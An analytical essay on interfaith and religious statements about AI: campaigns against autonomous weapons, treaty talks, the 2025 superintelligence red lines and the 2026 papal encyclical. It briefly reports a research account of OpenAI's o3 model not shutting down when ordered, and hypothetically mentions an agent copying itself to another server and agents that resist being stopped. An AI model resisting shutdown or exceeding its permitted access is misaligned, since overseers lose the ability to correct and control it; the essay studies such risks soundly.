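In February 2021 the World Council of Churches (a global fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches), Soka Gakkai International and Pax Christi Northern California issued *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity*, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021). They opened it for signature on the first International Day of Human Fraternity.

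The text no longer claimed that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It put dignity first, saying that nobody should reduce a human person "to a set of numbers". It also said that AI cannot match human empathy and mercy, and that meeting human suffering face to face keeps some humanity in war. Whether or not this was intended, the change made the text less vulnerable to technical progress.

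The campaigns also addressed uses beyond the battlefield. The World Council of Churches' text warns that fully autonomous weapons could be used in policing, border control, insurrection and domestic terrorism, and that machine learning tends to repeat existing biases at the expense of vulnerable people. The harm from biased weapons is thus partly an existing harm in a new setting. But the objection from bias, like the older claim about civilians, would weaken if engineers fixed the problem.

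The 2021 request was for states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force and to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. The drafters evidently saw these as one policy, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which had described such a ban as the way to retain human control.

In 2023, an interfaith group that had formed at a meeting in Costa Rica asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. It also asked them to regulate weapons with limited autonomy to protect that control. This two-part demand has an advantage over a ban on everything that selects and attacks targets by itself. Such a ban would cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, and few navies would give that gun up. The two-part demand would allow it under rules, because it targets missiles rather than people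 and so does not offend human dignity.

The division is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks, because the weapon targets an object but also kills the crew. Under the 2023 wording, a state could argue that the weapon does not target people and needs only regulation. The Holy See's version from November 2026 is somewhat wider. It would also prohibit systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, though lawyers could dispute whether a tank crew's deaths are accidental. It also asks for a moratorium while states negotiate.

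The 2023 drafters used the term "digital dehumanisation" for treating people as data points in an automated attack. They also relied on the conviction that machines will never be conscious, and said that many AI scientists largely share it. The argument doesn't need this claim, because a government that let even a conscious machine decide whom to kill would still have handed over a decision that the government owed to the person killed.

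Pax Christi International described the fifteen endorsers as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations, but the list published by the World Council of Churches also includes the New Zealand and Hungarian branches of the secular campaign. Six of the fifteen endorsers are from New Zealand, and the only plainly Buddhist organisation is Soka Gakkai International. The later call made a more precise demand than the 2014 declaration, but the declaration had many more signatories.

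The World Council of Churches has also acted on its own. In November 2019 its executive committee adopted a minute calling on member churches to lobby their governments for an international ban. The council joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that year and later published a campaign guide for churches. In June 2026, according to Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, it signed a statement asking states and technology companies to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That request goes well beyond autonomous weapons, because a person still approves the strike in many kill chains that use AI.

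### What meaningful human control requires

Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 request defines meaningful human control, although both depend on it. The Holy See's 2026 paper comes closer to a usable definition. According to RIIAL, whoever authorises an attack should take account of the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences. The equipment and procedures must give that person a real opportunity to question and refuse the machine's recommendation. The means of control must also keep working when communications fail. Supervision does not count if operations move too fast for a person to intervene.

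These conditions would rule out much of what armies might want to call human control, such as an officer approving a new target every few seconds. They also carry a military risk, because an army that waits for its officers to think may lose to one that doesn't. The Holy See answers that speed must not be the supreme criterion. This is a coherent moral position, but it is unlikely to persuade a general whose opponent has not adopted it, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty that binds both sides.

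Governments in the UN talks have moved towards a similar idea under another name. Soka Gakkai International reports growing support at a March 2026 meeting for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase allows the required degree of control to vary with the weapon and its surroundings. That is sensible for the ship's gun, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant state to decide that its own context requires very little control.

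### The treaty talks in late 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision.

Supporters of a treaty had reason for hope before the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument had risen from 42 in September 2025 to 70 in March 2026. That September, a group of government experts agreed on what an instrument might contain, though not on whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty.

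The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the collapse to Russian objections after an all-night session. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

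Both descriptions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, states now have a mandate to write something. But the countries that blocked a binding treaty in November can block one again in 2028, and according to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

The UN General Assembly works by majority vote, and support there is much wider. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later, according to Glavcom's *«Машини – це інструменти»*. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate. Almost every country that can be persuaded seems to have been in favor for some time, and the few opponents include countries that build these weapons.

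### Whether the religious campaign affected the talks

The Holy See takes part in the convention alongside states and raised autonomous weapons there in November 2013, a year before the interfaith declaration. Pope Francis sought a ban in 2024, including in his message to the Hiroshima meeting, and Pope Leo appealed to the Geneva conference in October 2026. The interfaith organisations had a smaller presence than the Holy See. Their side event at the UN talks in August 2024 had Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Bahá'í speakers and drew about 40 participants, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Faith communities reject autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

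Secular campaigners clearly find the religious texts useful. In 2026 Human Rights Watch cited both popes and the 2023 interfaith call when it urged undecided states to support regulation. Diplomats have also come to speak in moral terms. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in August the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". Pax Christi International's secretary general had used a similar image, an "ethical line", at the launch in 2014. The resemblance may suggest religious influence, but many secular critics also talk this way. To show that limits were urgent, the same two officials argued that governments could not sit by while the people who build AI were themselves asking for limits, according to Fortune (2026).

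Governments that changed their position because of a religious appeal are harder to find. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Soka Gakkai International names one in its 2026 text, though both would have had good reason to publicize one. Support for a binding instrument grew from 90 states in 2023, by Pax Christi International's count, to 130 in 2026, by Human Rights Watch's. Over the same period drones transformed the war in Ukraine, which could explain much of the growth. The religious groups also worked inside the secular campaign, so their influence is hard to separate from the campaign's. Their demands often closely match the campaign's, and the two-part demand of 2023 is almost the same as the one the campaign makes today.

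Russia is the least encouraging case. Vakhtang Kipshidze of the Moscow Patriarchate is on the 2015 list of signatories, yet Russia led efforts to block progress in 2023 and objected again in 2026. His signature doesn't commit the church, let alone the Russian government. Still, the religious campaign surely had its best chance of making a distinctive contribution in countries where secular disarmament groups have little access, and there is no sign so far that it has made one there.

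### Why this is a different risk from loss of control

In the cases that most concern the interfaith signatories, the weapon works as its makers intended. A commander activates it, and it finds and kills someone who fits its instructions. The commander could have kept the decision to kill but chose to delegate it to the weapon. That delegation is wrong even if the commander can recall the weapon at any moment. Being unable to recall it would be a separate problem, loss of control.

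An autonomous weapon is objectionable on grounds of dignity even if it works perfectly. The risk of losing control of a general AI system is different, because it would disappear if the system accepted correction flawlessly. Many other worries would remain, such as who gives the system orders.

The risks from autonomous weapons overlap in places with those from advanced AI. The Holy See's 2026 paper warns that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Soka Gakkai International fears that if such weapons become the normal way to fight, humans will lose the power to end wars. In both cases, people could lose control of a war even while each army could still switch off its own machines. The result might be as deadly as if the machines had resisted human control.

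This difference determines which of the 2014 arguments carry over to general AI. The argument about accuracy does not, because it rests on machines being too incompetent for the task, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that machines become extremely competent. The argument about accountability carries over for ordinary harms, but a court can do little after a catastrophe. The argument about starting wars applies more loosely, in that a company racing to build a powerful system gains most of the benefit while people who had no say share the risk.

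The dignity argument applies wherever a machine passes judgement on a person, as when software decides an asylum claim. It applies much less to an AI agent that copies itself to another server to finish a programming task, because that agent isn't judging anybody. This makes it harder to build a religious case against dangerous AI on the weapons campaign, since the dignity argument is the one that technical progress weakens least, but also the one that applies least to loss of control.

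Of the campaigns' arguments, the case for acting early applies best to general AI, and is stronger there than for weapons. States could ban landmines after seeing the injuries, but they might not get another chance to act after a real loss of control over AI. Verification may also be easier, at least for now, because training a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, which is harder to hide than a change to a drone's software.

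The 2023 call's ban on weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control could also be extended to general AI with little rewriting. The ban depends on a property of the system, whatever the target, so someone could apply the same test to an AI agent or a frontier model. "Control" would then have to mean that people can reliably stop the system, instead of that they decide on each use of force. The call's ban on weapons that target people has no obvious equivalent for general AI. Pope Leo came close to a rule about control in his October 2026 appeal, when he said that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", but he did not ask for a ban on the powerful one.

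## Superintelligence and loss of control: the joint statements of 2025

In their Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, Jewish and Christian leaders meeting in Rome in October 2025 wrote that "we must not develop superintelligence" until people agree that it is safe, controllable and "desired by the broader public". Neither the Rome Call nor the campaigns against autonomous weapons had drawn a red line at superintelligence. The red line takes up one sentence of the joint statement, and most of the rest is about accuracy, bias, privacy and what chatbots do to human relationships.

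### The date and the signatories

The leaders almost certainly signed on 22 October, though one report says 23 October. Deseret News (2025) published photographs of the signing at the Chancellery Palace in Rome, dated Wednesday 22 October, and the theologian Ted Peters gives the same date in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025). Christian Daily put the summit on 23 October, but EPPC's press release has that date, so the reporter may have confused the announcement with the event. The Future of Life Institute released its secular call to prohibit superintelligence also on 22 October.

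Christian Daily names six signatories: Kristine Torjesen, Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem, and Rabbi David Bashevkin. EPPC also names its president, Ryan Anderson, and its fellow Carter Snead. A photograph shows the Reverend Marian Edmonds-Allen signing. The group had about 40 members. Paolo Benanti helped open the summit, and Elder Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, presented a project there, but the reports describe both as participants without mentioning whether they signed.

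Deseret News reports that the participants' religions and organisations represent more than 2 billion people. Like the Rome Call's 85 percent, this figure does not measure agreement.

### One sentence in ten pages

The ten-page document has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. The signatories think AI is already doing harm. They say biased systems perpetuate discrimination, systems that sound authoritative weaken people's judgement, and systems built for efficiency leave out nuances that matter in difficult questions. In a passage that Peters quotes, they say people must reject AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners or religious authorities, and they object to addictive design.

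Their other proposals include independent evaluation of AI systems, protection for children, and a requirement that AI cite its sources and limitations, according to the National Association of Evangelicals, which Kim leads. Joseph Meaney, in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *The Discipline of Algorethics*, writes that besides its request on superintelligence, the statement has a section on surveillance and weapons that proposes negotiating an international convention against fully autonomous war. The published accounts of the statement mention neither nuclear war nor human extinction.

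Those accounts also show how easily readers can miss the red line on superintelligence in the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025). The evangelical association's summary, EPPC's release, Deseret News's report and the abstract in Calvin University's catalogue entry do not mention superintelligence. Neither does Meaney, although he goes through the document almost principle by principle. Two of these accounts come from organisations whose presidents signed the statement. The evangelical association also calls the document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", which is a different text with six principles.

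The summit's other follow-up plans included a project in which computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would test how accurately AI programs describe religions. Gong presented it on the first day, Deseret News (2025) reported. Tyler Deaton, founder of the American Security Foundation, which convened the meeting, compared the result to a seal of approval for consumers. He also promised a workshop to teach faith leaders about AI and called AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom".

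The signatories may have considered superintelligence the gravest matter and seen no need to write about it at length. In the passages that Christian Daily quotes, they call nothing else a "collective moral red line", and they rarely state so flatly what must not happen. But a red line depends on people remembering it and objecting when someone crosses it, and it isn't clear that organisations that leave it out of their own summaries are prepared to do that.

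### What "safe" would require

The signatories object to developing superintelligence, so the proof of safety has to come before the system exists. A drug company can test a new medicine on volunteers before anyone declares it safe, but the red line forbids building the system that would need testing. The evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, and weaker systems may be a poor guide. A model might obey its developers because it is unable to disobey, and they could learn little from that about how a model able to disobey would behave.

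The signatories also don't specify how safe AI systems must be. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the secular statement, wants scientists to work out how to build systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" (quoted in Hardin), whether through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or malicious use. Hardly any technology meets that standard. Anyone who accepts a lower one must decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and the signatories in Rome gave no figure.

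### What "controllable" adds

A system that carries out every order is controllable but not necessarily safe, because a dictator who owns it can do enormous harm. A superintelligence that looked after people kindly and well, but that nobody could overrule or switch off, might in a sense be safe without being controllable. Some people might accept that arrangement, but the signatories evidently would not, because their next sentence reads: "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity."

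The joint statements do not say who must have control. If one company could shut the system down, it would be controllable in the ordinary sense, but everyone outside the company would depend on the company's judgement. A stricter reading would require that governments or some public body could also shut the system down.

Shutdown tests are the most direct evidence available of whether AI can be controlled, and developers cannot assume that even systems much weaker than superintelligence will pass them. Peters mentions a Wall Street Journal account of work by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which OpenAI's o3 model did not shut down when ordered. He wonders whether a machine self is emerging. The requirement that AI be controllable applies either way, since a system with no inner life could still fail to shut down.

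### What "desired by the broader public" would require

This is the easiest of the three conditions to start measuring. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its secular statement, 64 percent said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development (Hardin reports both figures). The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the poll, which is a reason for some caution, but the margin is wide.

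The poll shows that the condition is unmet, but what would meet it is less clear. A majority of Americans could hardly count as the broader public, since people everywhere would share the danger, and no worldwide vote has ever been held. Public opinion might also swing quickly if a company promised a cure for cancer. That matters less than it seems to, because the conditions apply together, and a system that nobody had shown to be safe would still be ruled out however much the public wanted it.

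Public desire for superintelligence is a surprising condition for religious leaders to set. The campaigners against autonomous weapons argued that a machine must never decide to kill a person, and they made no exception for public support. If superintelligence were wrong in the same way, public support could not make it right. The condition therefore suggests that the signatories object mainly to the risk, and to companies imposing it on people who never agreed to it. But the signatories also describe companies as moving "beyond tools to build superintelligence", which suggests an objection to superintelligence itself. If only tools can serve humanity, a superintelligence never could, however many people wanted one. The most likely way to reconcile the two positions is that a superintelligence under firm human control would still count as a tool, but the drafters could have made this clearer.

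The signatories also did not say who should judge whether the technology is safe. They say that "humans must agree" on the red line, so the "we" who must find a superintelligence safe seems to mean humanity, which has no procedure for reaching such an agreement. A sensible reader will probably assume that scientists should assess safety and control, and that governments or voters should speak for the public. The signatories did not ask for religious leaders to have a part in the decision.

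### A ban, a pause or a condition

News reports used different terms for the similar secular statement. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, called it a ban, while The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) used both "pause" and "moratorium". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense".

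"Conditional prohibition" best describes the sentence from Rome. A pause normally has an end date, and this has none. If people never reach agreement, nobody would ever be allowed to build the system. The signatories also put the burden of proof on the builders, who must win agreement first, rather than requiring critics to show that disaster is likely. Russell's description is too mild for either text, because both also require public support. The practical result is a ban for as long as nobody can meet the conditions.

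The signatories weakened their demand by addressing it to humanity in general. In 2014, religious leaders called on governments to work towards a ban on autonomous weapons. Here, "humans" must agree on a red line, and no government has to pass a law. An AI executive could sincerely say that humanity should agree on such a line, yet keep building until it does. She might add that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes an answer from Tristan Harris, a signatory of the secular statement, that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it demonstrably cannot control. This is a good reason for both countries to stop together, but a weaker one for a company to stop if it expects the others to continue.

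The hardest word to interpret in the sentence may be "develop". Suppose a company trains its next general model to be better at medical research, and the model also improves at programming, persuasion and designing AI systems, but doesn't yet outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. If the company has thereby begun to develop superintelligence, the red line applies to ordinary work at every leading AI company. Otherwise, it applies only to the final step, which the developers may not recognise until they have taken it.

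Moore's answer is to build AI tools but not superintelligence. In a May 2025 letter to President Trump, which Peters co-signed, Moore and other Christian leaders wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly and quickly produce powerful tools for medical cures and other practical uses, but they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The distinction works well for software that only predicts the shapes of proteins, but much less well for general models, where the same improvement can make a model both more useful for finding cures and more dangerous. Applying the red line to general models would require a measurable threshold well short of superintelligence, and neither the letter nor the red line includes one.

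### The secular statement of the same day

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". A paragraph of context on the website, which is not part of the statement, mentions "potential human extinction".

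The three religious signatories whom the institute named at the launch are all Christians. Moore and Kim are evangelicals, and Benanti is a Franciscan friar. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. It also notes that the statement was far from the views of the White House, where the science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. Signing therefore carried some political risk for Moore.

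The three may have meant different things by signing. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", which is hard to reconcile with ever lifting the prohibition. Kim objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters" and to rushing to build machines that people cannot control. His wording is compatible with building superintelligence under the right conditions.

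Moore and Kim signed both texts that day, and the Jewish-Christian statement defines superintelligence in almost the same words as the institute's announcement. In the secular text scientists judge safety and control, whereas in the Jewish-Christian text "we" do. This makes the secular text easier to apply, since observers can at least survey the relevant scientists. The secular text also calls for a prohibition, which normally implies law, while the leaders in Rome spoke of a moral line. The religious leaders set a higher bar for public opinion, because their word "desired" means that people want superintelligence, while the secular text requires only buy-in, which people can give to something they have merely come to accept.

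### The Fraternity appeal of September 2025

Almost six weeks earlier, a working group at the Vatican had made much the same request more forcefully in *Fraternity in the age of AI*. Benanti assembled the group for an event of the Fratelli Tutti Foundation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*. A copy of the appeal titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) is dated 12 September and lists 18 drafters, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the musician will.i.am and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. Three others signed it, including the physicist Giorgio Parisi and the journalist Maria Ressa.

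The appeal has some features of an interfaith text. The drafters say that they come from many faiths, they met at the Vatican, and they appeal to the "human family". But no one is listed as the representative of a religion. Benanti, a friar, is listed as the group's scientific coordinator. The most senior religious leader connected with the appeal is its recipient, Pope Leo XIV. A Muslim or Hindu reader could agree with every line but would have no reason to think that anyone had signed on behalf of their religion. The appeal is better evidence of what leading AI researchers wanted from the pope than of what religions agree on.

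The September statement treats control more thoroughly than the October one. It says that building uncontrollable systems is "morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". On that basis, it says nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and clear public consent. The general rule also covers systems well below superintelligence, which the October red line does not. For example, it would prohibit an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers and resists being stopped, even if the agent were worse than most people at most things.

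They also asked for a binding international treaty with red lines and an independent institution with powers to enforce it. They wanted independent testing before deployment and throughout a system's life, and an end to the "irresponsible race" towards ever more powerful AI. They wrote that AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions, especially in military applications. On the four-level scale, the appeal requests measures on superintelligence, loss of control and autonomous weapons. It has only general wording on nuclear war and on extinction, which it covers in a line about avoiding "catastrophic effects on humans and society". The drafters also covered present harms, including job displacement, mass surveillance and AI's demand for energy and water.

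Two versions of the appeal are in circulation. The dated copy shortens and rewords several passages, and one change affects the prohibition on superintelligence. The longer version requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely before the prohibition is lifted, as does the secular statement of October. In the dated copy, they need only agree that it "can be done" safely. If scientists believed that a safe method existed but doubted that companies in a hurry would use it, the prohibition could be lifted under the dated copy but not under the longer version.

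In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti again calls for binding treaties and red lines with independent oversight.

### Nigeria's coalition and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Nigerian Christians and Muslims had asked for a related prohibition before either Rome text. Leaders of the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a national Muslim body, met in Abuja in November 2024 with the Future of Life Institute's support. Their communiqué, as the Nigerian Tribune reported it, does not mention superintelligence or AGI. They recommended training, AI literacy and a voice for religious leaders in policy, and asked the government for resources such as materials for computerised school examinations. They called AI "value-neutral", with effects that depend on how people govern and apply it, a view that gives little reason to forbid a kind of AI outright.

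Five months later they went much further. At a press conference in Kaduna, Khalid Aliyu, secretary-general of Jama'atu Nasril Islam, spoke for a Nigerian Religious Coalition on AI made up of the two religious bodies and the institute. The Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria* quotes him as saying, "We should prohibit uncontrollable Artificial General Intelligence". *Religious coalition seeks retrospection on questions around AI*, a news agency report reposted by nothernbrains (2025), dates the press conference to 17 April 2025.

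AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so this prohibition could take effect sooner. It is also narrower, because it covers only uncontrollable AGI. The coalition gave no test for whether a system is uncontrollable and set no conditions for lifting the prohibition, though a system that people could control would presumably fall outside it. The coalition named three harms: the disempowerment of workers, damage to human relationships and a loss of human agency. These are close to the concerns of the Rome Call and far from the scenario of a machine that resists shutdown. Still, the coalition did request a measure on loss of control, since it asked for a prohibition on AGI that is "uncontrollable".

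The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has a broader base and is less religious. Dawn reported that Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups had announced it together. It has 34 principles under five themes, the first of which is keeping humans in charge. Tegmark, who helped to coordinate it, called it a response to a "race to replace" people. It is not an interfaith statement, because religious groups were only one part of a political coalition. In polling reported on its website, neither Trump voters nor Harris voters gave majority support to fast development with minimal regulation on any issue tested. This is further evidence that the condition of public support set in Rome is unmet, at least in the United States.

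### Whether 2025 was a turning point

The red lines of 2025 compare as follows.

| Text | Who adopted it | What they opposed | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian coalition, 17 April | Christian and Muslim bodies, with a secular nonprofit | Uncontrollable AGI | No conditions given |
| Letter to President Trump, 21 May | Christian leaders | Smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control | No conditions given |
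| Fraternity appeal, 12 September | Experts meeting at the Vatican | Uncontrollable systems; superintelligence | For superintelligence, scientific consensus and public consent |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October | AI scientists, policymakers and other public figures, including a few clergy | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Jewish-Christian statement, 22 October | Religious leaders and scholars | Superintelligence | Agreement that it is safe, controllable and wanted |

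The Jewish-Christian statement appears to be the first interfaith statement to name superintelligence. None of the earlier interfaith texts discussed so far does so, including the Rome Call, the Hiroshima texts, and the weapons declarations of 2014, 2021 and 2023. There were few other candidates. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) inventories religious work on AI, and its US entries are mostly single-tradition efforts, such as the Southern Baptists' principles and a Catholic bishops' letter to Congress. The Nigerian coalition raised loss of control first, six months before the Jewish-Christian statement.

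The year 2025 was a turning point in the vocabulary of these statements. In less than a year, religious leaders on two continents went from stating general duties to naming a kind of AI that nobody should build. But few religions were involved. Christians took part every time, joined by Muslims in Nigeria and Jews in Rome, whereas leaders of eleven religions had gathered in Hiroshima. The change also came more than two years after AI researchers and company heads had publicly warned of extinction.

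A turning point should also change what people do next, and the evidence of that is mixed. In March 2026 the Nigerian coalition held a symposium where, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, speakers warned about human dignity, social stability and the country's cultural values, and called for regulation. That May, participants at a summit in Athens reaffirmed the Jewish-Christian statement, and the coalition behind it was growing, so the red line gained new supporters. But the National Association of Evangelicals again summarised the statement by its five principles and left out superintelligence. The summit's main new project, Moral Compass, will bring religious and technical communities together, train leaders, and measure how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. In the association's account, none of the project's tasks involve deciding whether a superintelligence would be safe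 or stopping anyone from building one.

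## Slowing AI and keeping it out of nuclear command: the papal encyclical and the Rome Declaration of 2026

The red lines of 2025 mostly concerned machines that nobody had built yet, but two texts connected with the Vatican in 2026 dealt more with what developers and nuclear-armed states were already doing. Pope Leo XIV called for slower AI development in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May. In July the participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted the Rome Declaration, which contains requests about nuclear command, self-improving AI and a coordinated slowdown. The nuclear requests are the most detailed. Neither text is an interfaith statement, though the declaration comes closer than the encyclical, which is the teaching of one church.

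### What the encyclical asks for

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the Catholic Church and often a wider public. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* was about industrial workers, so the date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a social upheaval comparable to industrialization.

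Leo called for robust regulation of AI and for a slowdown, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). This is a requested measure on the four-level scale, but the request alone doesn't show which risk he wanted to reduce. Slower development would give workers time to retrain, legislators time to write rules, and researchers time to find out whether they can control a new model. Someone could want a slowdown to protect jobs without believing that a machine could ever resist its operators, so the request counts only as general wording on loss of control, superintelligence and extinction.

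Leo also warned AI companies against building "a new Tower of Babel", as quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges ‘Pause’ or ‘Slowdown’ of AI Development After Leo’s Encyclical* (2026). In the biblical story, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language. The image suits a criticism of ambition but fits loss of control less well, because the tower never acts against its builders. It also gives engineers no way to tell which AI systems the warning covers.

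At the launch, Leo said that over the previous year he had heard "very troubling voices" describe increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively" (OSV News, 2026). He might have meant that governments cannot regulate such weapons, or that commanders cannot direct them once they are active. The first problem calls for a treaty, but a treaty would not solve the second. He had also heard about present harms from algorithms that deny people healthcare, jobs and security because of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice". The speech was not part of the encyclical, so it does not affect the encyclical's rating.

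### Responses from outside the Catholic Church

Less than two weeks after Leo presented the encyclical, Anthropic called for a global pause or slowdown because people might lose control of AI, according to the National Catholic Register. The newspaper said the company's concerns echoed the pope's. The timing is weak evidence that he influenced Anthropic, which had its own reasons to worry about the systems it was building.

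The participants in the July assembly, including religious leaders, supported efforts "in the spirit of" the encyclical. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists founded in 1957 to reduce the danger of nuclear war, helped organise the assembly and said the encyclical had inspired the discussions.

Neither response commits another religion to what Leo wrote. A Muslim or Buddhist leader could welcome the encyclical's spirit but reject its Christian account of the human person, or agree with Leo about dignity but think a slowdown unwise. The call for a slowdown has secular supporters, but these responses don't show that several faiths share it.

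### Leo's remarks in September

*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) reports that Leo had been speaking about a pause long before the uproar over the idea in September. On 28 September, on the flight home from France, a journalist asked him what countries, especially the United States and China, should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo replied that the concerns of AI specialists were not "fake news" and deserved to be taken seriously. ABC News reported that he also said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

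Leo went further in another answer, saying the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study so that AI would not reach a point where it "could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation" (Angelus News, *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*). The first outcome is extinction, while the second could happen with everyone alive and well, if machines came to make the important decisions. Leo also warned against letting power, competition and the race towards AGI determine how AI develops.

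On the four-level scale, Leo's answer counts as naming extinction. But he gave it at a press conference, and such a reply carries far less authority in the Catholic Church than an encyclical. He also spoke only for his own church.

In the answers that the two outlets quoted, he wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet and examine "what is happening already and what could be down the road". He did not ask anyone to pause, and his request was milder than the encyclical's call for a slowdown. This does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind, because he was asked what governments should do, and talking is an obvious first step.

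Leo relied on specialists to assess the danger, which is sensible for someone who does not specialise in AI. It means that an unbeliever can weigh his warning without accepting any theology, but it also limits what the warning adds. Specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and Leo's advice to take their concerns seriously would apply whether the chance were one in five or one in a thousand. How much progress a society should give up to avoid the danger depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth.

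### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

The assembly met from 14 to 16 July. Pugwash lists Nobel laureates, nuclear policy experts, scientists, AI industry representatives, AI workers and religious leaders among the participants. They spent the first two days in panels and working groups and launched the declaration on the third.

According to its heading, the participants adopted the declaration, but no signatures follow the text. The roughly 200 people who attended therefore can't be counted as signatories, and some may have let pass a sentence they disliked. Pugwash does not identify the drafters or the religions present. A small group probably prepared most of the text, since two days is very little time for so many people to negotiate six principles line by line.

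| Risk | Level in the Rome Declaration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Measure requested | Liability for developers, and education in media and AI literacy |
| Autonomous weapons | General wording | "Restraint" in the most destabilising uses of AI |
| Nuclear war | Measure requested | A treaty on AI in nuclear command, and the elimination of nuclear weapons |
| Superintelligence | General wording | A slowdown of frontier AI |
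| Loss of control | Measure requested | No fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to halt it |
| Extinction | Measure requested | A "digital commons" on existential threats, including "ungoverned AI" |

The rating for extinction is generous. The participants wanted the digital commons, apparently a shared pool of data, to help people understand these threats and act against them, but they did not explain how it would work. The rating for autonomous weapons is surprisingly low, since speakers had discussed such weapons during the panels and the interfaith campaigns had sought a ban for more than a decade.

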